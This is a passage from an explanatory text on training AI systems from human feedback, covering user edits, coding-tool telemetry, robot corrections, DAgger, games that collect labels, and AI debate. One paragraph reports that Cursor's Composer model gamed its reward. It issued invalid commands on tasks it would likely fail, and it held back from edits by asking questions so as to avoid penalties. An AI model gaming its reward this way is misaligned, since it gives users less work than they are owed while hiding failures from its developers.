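Imitation leaves out the original draft, the preference leaves out how much the user changed, and the cost leaves out what the user wrote instead. The three readings also treat an unedited draft differently. Imitation counts it as a perfect example and the cost model records a zero, but preference training learns nothing from it because the draft and the final version are the same.

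### When users fix only part of a draft

To compare the three methods, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about how people edit. The target is a policy π* that best balances a low expected edit cost against staying close to the original model. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns y into y′. The assumption is that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

If the target produces one version nine times as often as another, users are nine times as likely to edit the second into the first as the first into the second. The user must also have a probability of at least γ > 0 of producing the best possible response from any draft.

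The equation is a strong assumption because it implies that a user who sometimes corrects a misspelling must occasionally put it back in, unless the target never produces that misspelling.

Under these assumptions, editing brings a policy's output closer to the target. Edits leave the target's output unchanged on average, because the equation makes edits in opposite directions cancel out. Editing also turns at least a share γ of all drafts into the same best response, no matter which policy produced them. So one round of editing multiplies the distance between a policy and the target by at most 1 − γ, where distance means the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of texts.

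This leads to the bound for imitation. If the number of edits is proportional to log(|Π|/δ)/ε², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy falls short of the target by at most

ε + constant × (1 − γ) × D,

where D is the average distance between the original model and the target. More data lowers ε but leaves the second term unchanged. If D is 0.4, that term is 0.04 times the constant when γ is 0.9, and 0.36 times the constant when γ is 0.1.

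The leftover error is real, not just a weakness of the proof, because the model learns to imitate users' edited texts. Suppose every draft has three problems and each user fixes one of them at random. A perfect imitator will write drafts with one problem fixed and two remaining, even after a million edits. Developers could release the new model and collect fresh edits, which would reduce the distance again. But with γ at 0.1, the assumption guarantees only a tenfold reduction after 22 rounds, even if the model imitates each round's edits perfectly.

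The bound for preference training has no leftover term, because an edit that fixes one problem out of three still shows which version is better. But the number of edits it requires is proportional to

C · log(|Π|/δ) / ( β² σ′(−V)² ε² ).

C is large if the drafts and edits provide little information about the texts that other candidate policies would write. V limits how much a candidate can change the log probability of any text, and σ′ is the slope of σ. Raising V from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of edits by about 870.

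Learning from the cost has no leftover term either, and its bound doesn't need the assumption about how users edit. It requires a number of edits proportional to

( log(|Π|/δ) + K · d · log(|F|/δ) ) / ε²,

where F is the class of cost models and d measures how complex that class is. K is large if the original model rarely writes what the target would. For example, if the target always writes a text that the original model produces 1 per cent of the time, K is 100. Computing f̄ is impractical in general, so Misra and colleagues analysed this method but did not run it.

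### A test with simulated users

In Misra and colleagues' experiment, a small language model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger one simulated the user. Each type of document had its own hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A thorough editor applied the whole list, while a partial editor applied a random part of it. The researchers trained on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails and tested on 200 new documents, always with a thorough editor. The table gives the mean number of word edits per word of draft, so lower is better.

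| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors in training | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

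As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when it learned from partial editors. Its cost was then 0.93, almost as high as with no training. Preference training had a lower cost of 0.83, but this advantage is uncertain because imitation's result had a standard deviation of 0.19 over three runs, and the two methods' costs were 0.77 and 0.78 when a different model simulated the user in the test. The email results support the theory better, since preference training did equally well with both kinds of editor.

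The theory doesn't explain why preference training on thorough edits of summaries led to a cost of 1.08, worse than no training. One possible reason is that the models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetitions before measuring the cost, but that may not have removed all the damage.

They also tried two ways of combining the methods. One adds the imitation and preference objectives together, with a weight that sets the balance between them. The other trains several policies separately and chooses among them during use. In round t it picks the policy with the lowest value of

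average edit cost so far − α √(log t / N),

where N is how often the program has used that policy. The second part favours policies it has rarely tried. Switching had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method, but only just, at 0.159 compared with 0.161 for adding the objectives. Both are far better than the 0.58 for imitation alone and 0.87 for preferences alone. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work, so nobody yet knows which value of γ describes real people, or whether the equation does.

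### Writing the preference down

The two writing tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). After a user edits a document, a program called CIPHER prompts the model to describe in words a preference that would explain the change. For a new document, CIPHER looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the model's instructions. The user can read and correct the description. Because CIPHER doesn't change the model's weights, the company doesn't have to fine-tune a separate model for every user.

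If the user hardly changes a draft, CIPHER keeps the description of the user's preferences that it used to write that draft. Gao and colleagues did this because a model asked to explain a missing edit would conclude that the user has no preference.

With GPT-4 as both writer and simulated user, CIPHER reduced editing over 200 documents by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. But a program that knew the true preferences needed only about a fifth as much editing as CIPHER in both tasks. A simpler program that inferred one preference for all documents needed more editing on summaries than a program that learned nothing, probably because it applied the wrong style more strongly.

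Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73 per cent of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one from a program that copied from past edits. Three people edited CIPHER's summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers gave them, so this doesn't show how well CIPHER infers people's own preferences.

### Edits that contain new facts

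Real users may also have information that the model lacks. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 medical encounters in which a program drafted notes and clinicians edited them. The researchers estimate that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the program's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a potassium level from a blood test that was not in the input.

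All three ways of learning from the edit can then teach the model to make things up. Imitation trains it to write potassium levels without seeing the test, and preference training favours the note that includes a potassium level. Making up results may also lower the edit cost. If most doctors add that the potassium was normal, a model that always writes this will need fewer corrections on average, even if some of its notes are wrong.

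Clinicians' real edits are not public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to test this. They had a language model revise drafts of hospital summaries to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written. Three small models trained to imitate the revised versions captured more of what clinicians had recorded, but they also made more claims that the patient's earlier records did not support. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

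The researchers then used a program to undo the unsupported edits before training. This kept much of the improvement, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the trained and untrained models' summaries of ten hospital stays. When the model had been trained on all the edits, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported in eight cases. When it had been trained on the filtered edits, they judged the trained model's summary at least as well supported in nine. But in a check of 150 edits to one model's drafts, the program's judgement of whether the records supported the edit matched the clinicians' in only 78 per cent of cases.

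### What coding tools learn from a keypress

The code editor Cursor trains on the reactions of real users. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

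0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

When a developer rejects a code suggestion, the code isn't always wrong. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that decides whether to request a suggestion from signals such as typing speed and movement between files, without using the code itself. Over four months of use, it raised the acceptance rate from 18.4 to 34.2 per cent. Many of the rejected suggestions had probably come at a bad moment.

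Other tools learn from the edits programmers make to their own code. *NES* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Ant Group that learns from editing histories to predict where a programmer will make the next change and what it will be. More than 20,000 developers use it, and they accept about 43 per cent of its edits.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor had used a similar method on a model that carries out larger programming tasks. The company turned users' reactions into rewards and released new versions as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

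The model also learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. At first, training discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward to stop the model from editing less and less.

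### A push on the arm

When someone pushes a robot's arm, traditional control software lets the arm give way and then returns it to its planned path. If the robot is carrying a cup too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing the arm down. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

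They give each path ξ a value θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as its total height above the table, and θ holds the weights. The robot follows the path ξ_R that is best under its current estimate of θ. A push lasts only a moment, so the program spreads its effect smoothly along the rest of the path to guess the path ξ_H that the person intended. It then updates the weights:

θ ← θ + α( Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) ).

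If the planned path has a total height of 12, the intended path has 9, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which people choose pushes that improve the path a lot for little effort. The rule has the same form as Shivaswamy and Joachims's preference perceptron, except that the robot has to guess the improved path from a push.

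Ten people tested the method on a robot that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot than with one that returned to its original path, and the learning robot's paths were closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, participants gave the learning robot 5.1 and the other robot 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot more predictable. The researchers had chosen the objectives, and each task had only two features, both given to the robot in advance.

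With more features, one push can teach the robot things the person didn't mean. Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup slightly, and the rule would then make the robot give less weight to keeping it upright. The later study *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) therefore updates only the weight of the feature that best matches the correction. This is a kind of feature feedback, but the robot has to guess which feature the person meant.

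People can also correct a robot in words. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) considers one-sentence corrections that can change what a robot does while its policy's weights stay frozen. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train one reward model on all three kinds of feedback, much as Misra and colleagues combine several readings of an edit.

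### Why robots need data on their own mistakes

Many robots learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task, and the program learns which action goes with each situation. A mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it may choose wrongly at every later step. Suppose a task has T steps, and the program chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations from the demonstrations. There are T chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so the expected total can grow in proportion to T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the total could be as high as 10, compared with about Tε, or 0.1, if one mistake didn't lead to others.

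Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, solve this problem with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task and gets into situations of its own.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
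4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

To see why this works, let π_i be the policy in round i, and let ℓ_i(π) be the error rate of a policy π in the situations that π_i reaches. Training on all the data so far picks the policy with the lowest total error over the earlier rounds. For suitable loss functions, this is a no-regret learner, so after N rounds

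(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N is the regret per round, which shrinks towards zero. Each term on the left is a policy's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. Since these error rates average at most ε_N + γ_N, at least one policy must have an error rate no higher than that when it is in control. The M/T argument for mistake bounds works in much the same way.

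To bound the cost of those errors, suppose the expert takes over from the policy after some number of steps. Letting the policy continue for one more step adds to the cost only if it makes an error there. Let u be the most that one error can add if the expert handles everything afterwards. Over T steps, the total cost of a policy with error rate ε in its own situations is then at most uTε more than the expert's. In the example with 100 steps, if u is 5, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 for plain imitation.

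The advantage disappears if mistakes can't be repaired. If a robot drops a glass on the first step, even the best expert can't undo the failure, so u can be as large as T. The guarantee also has little value if no policy in the class can copy the expert in all the situations that come up, because ε_N is then large.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. More demonstrations did not help plain imitation, because the expert's laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from an error. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator got stuck whenever it came right up against one. DAgger recorded those situations and had the expert label them with the right action, so the imitator learned to get unstuck.

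### Taking over the controls

DAgger requires an expert to give the right action at every step while the robot stays in control. That is easy for a planning program like the expert in the Mario game, but awkward for a person. Many systems instead let someone watch the robot, take control when it goes wrong and then hand it back. The recording shows how to recover from the robot's mistakes, but it contains human actions only from moments when the person chose to step in. DAgger's bound doesn't cover this kind of data unless the robot was right the rest of the time.

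Such corrections can help a great deal. *Recova* (2026) reports that training with DAgger raised a robot arm's average success rate from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. Adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5 per cent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four workstations running at once, the robots' policy completed 22 of 31 attempts, and people were in control for 11 per cent of the time.

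*UniIntervene* (2026) reports 8.6 per cent higher average success and 57 per cent less human intervention than HiL-SERL, an earlier method that also learns from interventions, across five tasks with a real robot arm. The paper measures intervention as the share of steps under human control, so one long intervention can count for more than several short ones.

Human takeovers aren't always good examples for a robot to copy. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad control, because their complex bodies are hard to operate remotely. It cites earlier work in which the robot jumped abruptly and performed worse afterwards because the operator's hand didn't match the robot's at the moment of takeover. Imitating every recorded action would teach the robot those jumps too.

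### When nobody intervenes

Learning systems treat the absence of a correction differently. Imitation training copies an unedited draft, while the coding setup in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* records a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If nobody pushes Bajcsy's robot, the intended and planned paths are the same, so the weights don't change.

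If a supervisor is watching closely and can easily step in, but doesn't, that is good evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong. Suppose a robot fails in 10 per cent of its attempts, and the supervisor steps in for 80 per cent of the failures and never interrupts a successful attempt. Then 2.2 per cent of the uninterrupted attempts are failures. If the supervisor is watching several robots and catches only 20 per cent of the failures, the figure rises to 8.2 per cent, close to the overall failure rate of 10 per cent.

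That calculation assumes the supervisor overlooks failures at random. If they always miss the same kind of failure, such as a scratch on the far side of an object, training on uninterrupted attempts as good examples will reinforce that mistake. Even a careful supervisor may let a clumsy movement pass because correcting it isn't worth the effort, so an uninterrupted action may be acceptable but not the best.

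Fewer takeovers are therefore not enough to show that a robot works. In *Recova*'s fourth round on the mahjong task, nobody took over, but the policy completed only six of the seven attempts. Seven attempts is also a very small sample, since even a policy with a true takeover rate of 30 per cent would have about an 8 per cent chance of finishing seven independent attempts without a takeover.

One remedy, used in *HiL-ResRL* (2026), is to let the operator take control during an attempt but also have them label the result a success or a failure. The researchers chose human labels because automatic image classifiers are unreliable for delicate tasks, especially in factories where something may block the camera's view.

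## How can games collect supervision from people?

Developers can easily collect edits and takeovers because people already want the document finished or the robot to succeed. Games with a purpose rely instead on people's wish to be entertained. The designer has to find rules under which the moves that score points also produce good data.

### Two strangers and one picture

The best-known example is the ESP game, in which two players score by typing the same word for a picture without seeing each other's guesses. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes a server that pairs strangers at random. A game lasts two and a half minutes, and a pair that agrees on 15 pictures earns a large bonus.

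The agreed word becomes a label for the picture. It usually fits, because the picture is all that the two strangers have in common.

The first match is often a general word, such as "man" or "animal". The game therefore forbids that word the next time the picture appears and shows players up to six of these *taboo words*. If "zebra", "animal" and "stripes" are taboo, the next pair has to find another word, such as "mane" or "grass". When pairs keep passing on a picture, the game retires it.

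Players could cheat by using a website to agree that everyone will type "a" for every picture. Random pairing makes this difficult, and the game also checks that partners have different internet addresses. If players suddenly start matching much faster, which would suggest a shared trick, the server can pair them with recordings of earlier players.

In one test of label quality, 15 people looked at the first six labels for each of 20 pictures. On average, they said they would use 85 per cent of the labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 1.7 per cent had nothing to do with it. However, von Ahn and Dabbish selected the pictures from the 1,023 that had more than five labels at the time, so pictures on which players struggled to agree were probably under-represented.

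By July 2008, 200,000 players had contributed more than 50 million labels. Google bought a licence in 2006 to improve its image search, and closed its version in September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

### Comparing and guessing

The inventors of the ESP game later described three general designs for games of this kind. The ESP game uses *output agreement*, in which both players get the same input and must produce the same output.

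This design works badly for sounds. Law and von Ahn report in *Input-Agreement* (2009) that players of an early version with sound clips chose to pass 36 per cent of the time. One player might type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic", which mean much the same but don't match.

Their replacement, TagATune, uses *input agreement*. Two players each hear a clip and type descriptions that both can see. Each then decides whether the two clips are the same. They score only if both are right, so neither gains by misleading the other. Players passed on only 0.5 per cent of rounds.

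TagATune also produced labels such as "no vocals" and "no piano", which are rare in output-agreement games. Players were looking for differences between two clips, much as a teacher might tell a learner that a new animal has no stripes.

In the third design, the *inversion problem*, one player gives hints and the other tries to work out the original input. *Peekaboom* (von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006) describes a game in which a player called Boom sees a picture and a word from the ESP game, such as "dog". The partner, Peek, starts with a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks, a small circle of the picture appears on Peek's screen, and both players score when Peek types the word. Boom can also mark a spot with a ripple, for example to show that the word is "trunk" and not "elephant".

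| Game | Design | Period | Players | Data collected | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP game | Output agreement | Four months of 2003 | 13,630 | 1,271,451 labels | 85% of labels useful, 1.7% unrelated |
| TagATune | Input agreement | Seven months of 2008 | 14,224 | 108,558 labels that at least two players had entered | 78% of labels useful, 17% unrelated |
| Peekaboom | Inversion problem | August 2005 | 14,153 | 1,122,998 successful rounds | Boxes around objects overlapped volunteers' boxes by 75% |

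TagATune's labels look worse partly because players also used them to talk to each other. Law and von Ahn left words such as "same" and "diff" in the test, and attribute most of the unrelated labels to these words. Labels that several players had entered for a clip did clearly better than labels that only one had. Raters found 52 per cent of the single-player labels useful and 37 per cent unrelated.

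### Maps of what matters in a picture

Peekaboom collects features as well as labels. When Peek guesses "dog", Boom has revealed enough of the picture for a person to recognise the dog. The revealed part is a rationale, like the highlighted passages in Zaidan's film reviews, except that Boom has an incentive to keep it small. The hidden parts may also be relevant, since a tail may identify a dog just as well as a face.

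To draw a box around an object, von Ahn and colleagues kept the pixels that at least two players had revealed and grouped them into clusters. They measured the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. They didn't train a classifier on the data.

In *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues trained a model on data from a game. They started with a two-player game like Peekaboom but couldn't match enough pairs of players, so they made ClickMe, in which a neural network does the guessing. The player sees a picture and its category, and paints over the parts that matter most for recognising it. The network sees only those parts. The round ends when the right category is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds.

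ClickMe drew 1,235 players, who produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 pictures. For animals, they mostly painted the face. In a separate test, people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They reached their best performance with only 6 per cent of the pixels visible when the researchers chose those pixels using ClickMe maps. When the researchers instead chose pixels by what catches the eye during free viewing, people needed the whole picture to do as well.

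Linsley and colleagues then trained a network with an attention module, a component that strengthens or weakens the signals from different parts of a picture. At each layer l with such a module, they compared the network's attention map A_l with the players' map R_l:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ_l ‖ R_l/‖R_l‖ − A_l/‖A_l‖ ‖.

Dividing each map by its length means that only the relative emphasis counts. The table gives the results on held-out pictures in 1,000 categories.

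| Network | Wrong first answer | Right answer not in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network (ResNet-50) | 63.7% | 40.7% |
| With the new attention module | 53.9% | 31.0% |
| With the module and ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 27.7% |

Adding the module made a bigger difference than the maps, but the maps removed about 9 per cent of the errors that remained. Simple boxes around the objects helped less than the maps, so the detail in the maps was useful. Applying the maps directly to a network without the module didn't help. The error rates are high partly because the networks learned from only about 300,000 examples.

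Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same maps to study 84 existing networks. They measured which pixels most affected each network's answer and compared these with the players' maps, on a scale where 100 per cent is the agreement between two halves of the players. The best-matching network scored 38 per cent. Among networks more accurate than that one, the match with people got worse as accuracy rose, and the most accurate, which got 85.8 per cent of pictures right, scored 22 per cent. Half of the networks did no better than the average of all the players' maps, which mostly highlights the centre whatever the picture shows.

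So networks can recognise objects well without relying on the parts that people choose. But when Fel and colleagues trained four types of network to match the maps, all four became more accurate than versions trained only on labels. Their loss rewards a network for being sensitive to the right pixels. Ross and colleagues had avoided rewarding sensitivity because nobody knows how large the gradients should be. To get around this, Fel and colleagues rescaled every map to the same mean and spread before comparing them.

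### What agreement rewards

In the ESP game, a player does best by typing the answer the partner is likely to give, even if it is wrong. Suppose a photograph shows an onager, a kind of wild ass, and 80 per cent of players think it is a horse. A player who recognises the onager still does better to type "horse" first. Two experts paired by chance will probably do the same, because neither knows that the other is an expert. Requiring agreement from forty pairs wouldn't help, since all forty would agree on "horse". Once "horse" is taboo, a later pair may add "onager", but the photograph keeps the false label too.

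Rewarding agreement also favours uninformative answers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) models players who decide how hard to think and in what order to enter their words. If players want to match as early as possible, thinking only of common words and entering the most common first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the scoring makes players prefer rare matches, entering less obvious words can be an equilibrium instead, under certain conditions.

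*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, 2009) argues that many of the game's labels add little information because a language model could have predicted them from the labels already present. The researchers built a program that played the game without looking at the pictures. It matched its human partner on 69 per cent of all pictures and on 81 per cent of those with at least one taboo word. Taboo words force players to say something new, but they also hint at what the picture shows. Someone who sees that "sky" is taboo may type "blue".

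Another remedy is to add a third player. *A Framework for Exploring and Evaluating Mechanics in Human Computation Games* (Siu, Zook and Riedl, 2017) describes KissKissBan, a version of the ESP game in which an opponent bans common words. This version produced more varied labels.

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014), Waggoner and Chen proved more generally that output agreement draws out common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on, so the expert's private knowledge of onagers is lost. They also showed that if nobody can check the answers, no other scoring rule can do essentially better without assumptions about how the players' information is related.

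Letting players talk is not always harmful, though. For *Evaluating Singleplayer and Multiplayer in Human Computation Games*, Siu, Guzdial and Riedl (2017) built a version of Super Mario in which the task is to collect only the items that a particular shop would sell. Pairs sat side by side and could speak freely, and discussing the task was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Players scored for every item they picked up, right or wrong, so they had nothing to gain by agreeing on a false answer.

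### From players' errors to a classifier's error

It is tempting to think that enough agreement makes a label reliable. If each player is right at least half the time, the chance that n independent players are all wrong is at most 1/2ⁿ. But this is not the chance that an agreed label is wrong, because the cases in which players disagree have dropped out. With two possible answers and two players who are each right with probability p, independently of each other, an agreed answer is right with probability

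p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

If p is 0.9, an agreed answer has a 98.8 per cent chance of being correct. If p is 0.5, the chance is 50 per cent, however many players agree. For the onager, p is 0.2, so agreement lowers the chance of a correct answer from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, even if everyone answers honestly.

To bound a classifier's error, we need a limit on how many of the game's labels are wrong. A classifier can be wrong about a picture only if it disagrees with the game's label or if that label is wrong, so

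error ≤ rate of disagreement with the game's labels + rate of wrong labels.

If the classifier disagrees with 3 per cent of the labels on new pictures and 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, its error is at most 5 per cent. This bound holds whichever labels are wrong, but more data from the same game can't bring it below 2 per cent.

A stronger assumption gives a much better estimate of the classifier's error. If there are two classes and each label is wrong with the same probability η, regardless of the picture, a classifier with error e disagrees with the labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)e. With η at 2 per cent and disagreement at 3 per cent, e is about 1 per cent. But players' mistakes are rarely this random. They mislabel onagers far more often than zebras, and a classifier can learn to make the same mistakes.

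Designers can estimate the rate of wrong labels by mixing in pictures whose answers they already know. If the game labels all of 299 randomly chosen pictures like these correctly, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its labels are wrong. *Interplay of Game Incentives, Player Profiles and Task Difficulty* (Re Calegari and Celino, 2018) studies Night Knights, a game in which pairs of players sort NASA photographs into six categories. The game uses pictures with known answers to estimate how reliable each player is in each round, and gives unreliable players less weight.

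Both calculations assume that the labelled pictures are a random sample of the pictures the classifier will be used on. A game breaks this assumption when players skip difficult pictures. If a tenth of pictures never get a label, the 5 per cent bound applies only to the rest, and the classifier could be wrong about every unlabelled picture. The bound for all pictures is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.5 per cent.

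The ESP game also never records that something is absent from a picture. If a picture lacks the label "zebra", it may have no zebra in it, or nobody may have typed the word yet.

### Playing against the model

Some games reward people for finding a model's mistakes. In *Games for Fairness and Interpretability*, Chu, Gillani and Makini (2020) proposed a type of game called "Break the Bot". In one version, players would alter a street scene so that a program no longer recognised a stop sign, and would score more for smaller changes with larger effects. The paper does not test the idea. CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes-or-no questions that Talmor and colleagues published in 2022, came from a real game where players earned points for misleading a rival AI.

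Asking players to find a model's mistakes is, in principle, a good way to teach it. A player who finds a mistake and supplies the right answer does the same job as a teacher answering Angluin's equivalence queries, so a learner's mistake bound also limits how often players can fool it. Large neural networks don't have a useful bound of this kind, so in practice players may go on finding mistakes indefinitely.

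The data is also far from a random sample. Suppose "stripes mean zebra" is right for 98 per cent of photographs, and the exceptions are muddy zebras and horses in striped rugs. A program that uses this rule makes mistakes only on the exceptions, so players will find those. The rule "stripes mean horse" is always right for these photographs. A program that learned only from the game could adopt that rule and get 98 per cent of ordinary photographs wrong.

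Adding ordinary examples helps. Of 1,000 random photographs, about 980 support the original rule and 20 contradict it. If the program can choose only between these two rules, it takes 961 examples from the game before the other rule fits more of the data. A program that can also recognise rugs and mud can learn when each rule applies, and it needs the exceptions to do so.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions either normally or while trying to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources.

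Wallace, Williams and colleagues got a better result in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), where the task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a given text. They collected 20 rounds of examples, updating the model as they went. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26 per cent fewer errors than those trained on ordinary ones. The extra rounds may explain the better result, because players have to look for new weaknesses once the model has learned from the old ones. But they used only a few source texts and a test set written by experts, which probably favoured careful coverage of difficult cases. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that adversarial data can make a model worse on ordinary questions.

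For the same reason, a model's score on such data doesn't measure how often it errs in ordinary use. The score may also be an unfair way to compare models, since the players picked the examples to defeat one of them.

### Does play produce better data than pay?

Most human data for machine learning comes from paid workers or from the internet. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya et al., 2025) argues that relying on pay alone lowers data quality in the long run. It cites a classic experiment in which children who already liked drawing were promised a reward for it. Compared with other children, they made slightly worse drawings and later drew less in their free time. The paper also argues that splitting work into tiny repetitive tasks lowers quality further, because people lose interest and look for shortcuts. Many workers now take the shortcut of having a language model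 do the task.

Santy and colleagues suggest games as an alternative, because people play willingly and the rules still give the data some structure. Games could also capture data that is hard to buy, such as natural conversation. They base their argument on psychology and past examples, and do not run an experiment.

Night Knights provides some evidence against it. For one month, students at European universities could win a place on an expedition to see the 2017 solar eclipse. The table compares that month with the four months on either side.

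| | Before | During the competition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 285 | 174 | 174 |
| Photographs classified | 1,830 | 24,600 | 1,300 |
| Photographs classified per hour of play | 69 | 212 | 113 |
| Average minutes per player | 5.5 | 65 | 4 |

Average accuracy was also higher when there was a prize, rising from 74 to 81 per cent among casual players and from 83 to 90 per cent among frequent ones. However, the competition attracted different people, and Re Calegari and Celino measured accuracy against the game's final answers, which came from the same players whose accuracy they were measuring.

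The drop after the competition is a little like what happened with the children who stopped drawing, but it is weak evidence of the same effect. Players spent less time on the game than one might hope even before the prize, and only 17 of those who discovered it during the competition kept playing afterwards. Re Calegari and Celino attribute the slightly higher figures before the competition to advertising and novelty. A prize for one winner is also quite different from a few cents per label.

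Siu and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, in which Goh and colleagues tested two versions of the ESP game against an ordinary labelling app. People preferred the games, but the app produced better labels. This doesn't show whether people would keep using the app for as long as the games, so a game that people enjoy may still collect more good labels in total.

Santy and colleagues acknowledge that few machine learning researchers know how to design a game that people want to play, and that a game may attract some groups and put off others. They know of no game that has kept collecting data for machine learning over the long term, although games and volunteer projects in other sciences have lasted.

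Paying players is awkward too. If they create something valuable, they arguably deserve a share, but expecting money might weaken the motive that made their data good. Santy and colleagues suggest rewarding players afterwards without promising anything in advance. That may work once, but players who hear about it will presumably expect a reward next time.

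## Can judging or playing a game with an AI replace labelling?

Games with a purpose collect data that developers later use to train a model. In two other designs, the AI system is a player, and the person's actions during the game are the supervision. In *debate*, two AI systems argue and a person decides which one wins. Debate is meant for questions the person can't answer alone. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system work towards a goal that only the person knows. This design is meant for goals the person can't easily write down.

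### Checking one step of a long argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner. One system's gain is the other's loss, and both train on the verdicts. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

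Counting prime numbers shows how a judge who can check only one step can settle a long argument. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,024. The judge can't count them all but can tell whether a single number is prime. The right answer is 172, but the first system, Alice, says 173. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of Alice's is wrong. The second system, Bob, points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After ten splits only one number is left, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 11 × 13, so Bob wins.

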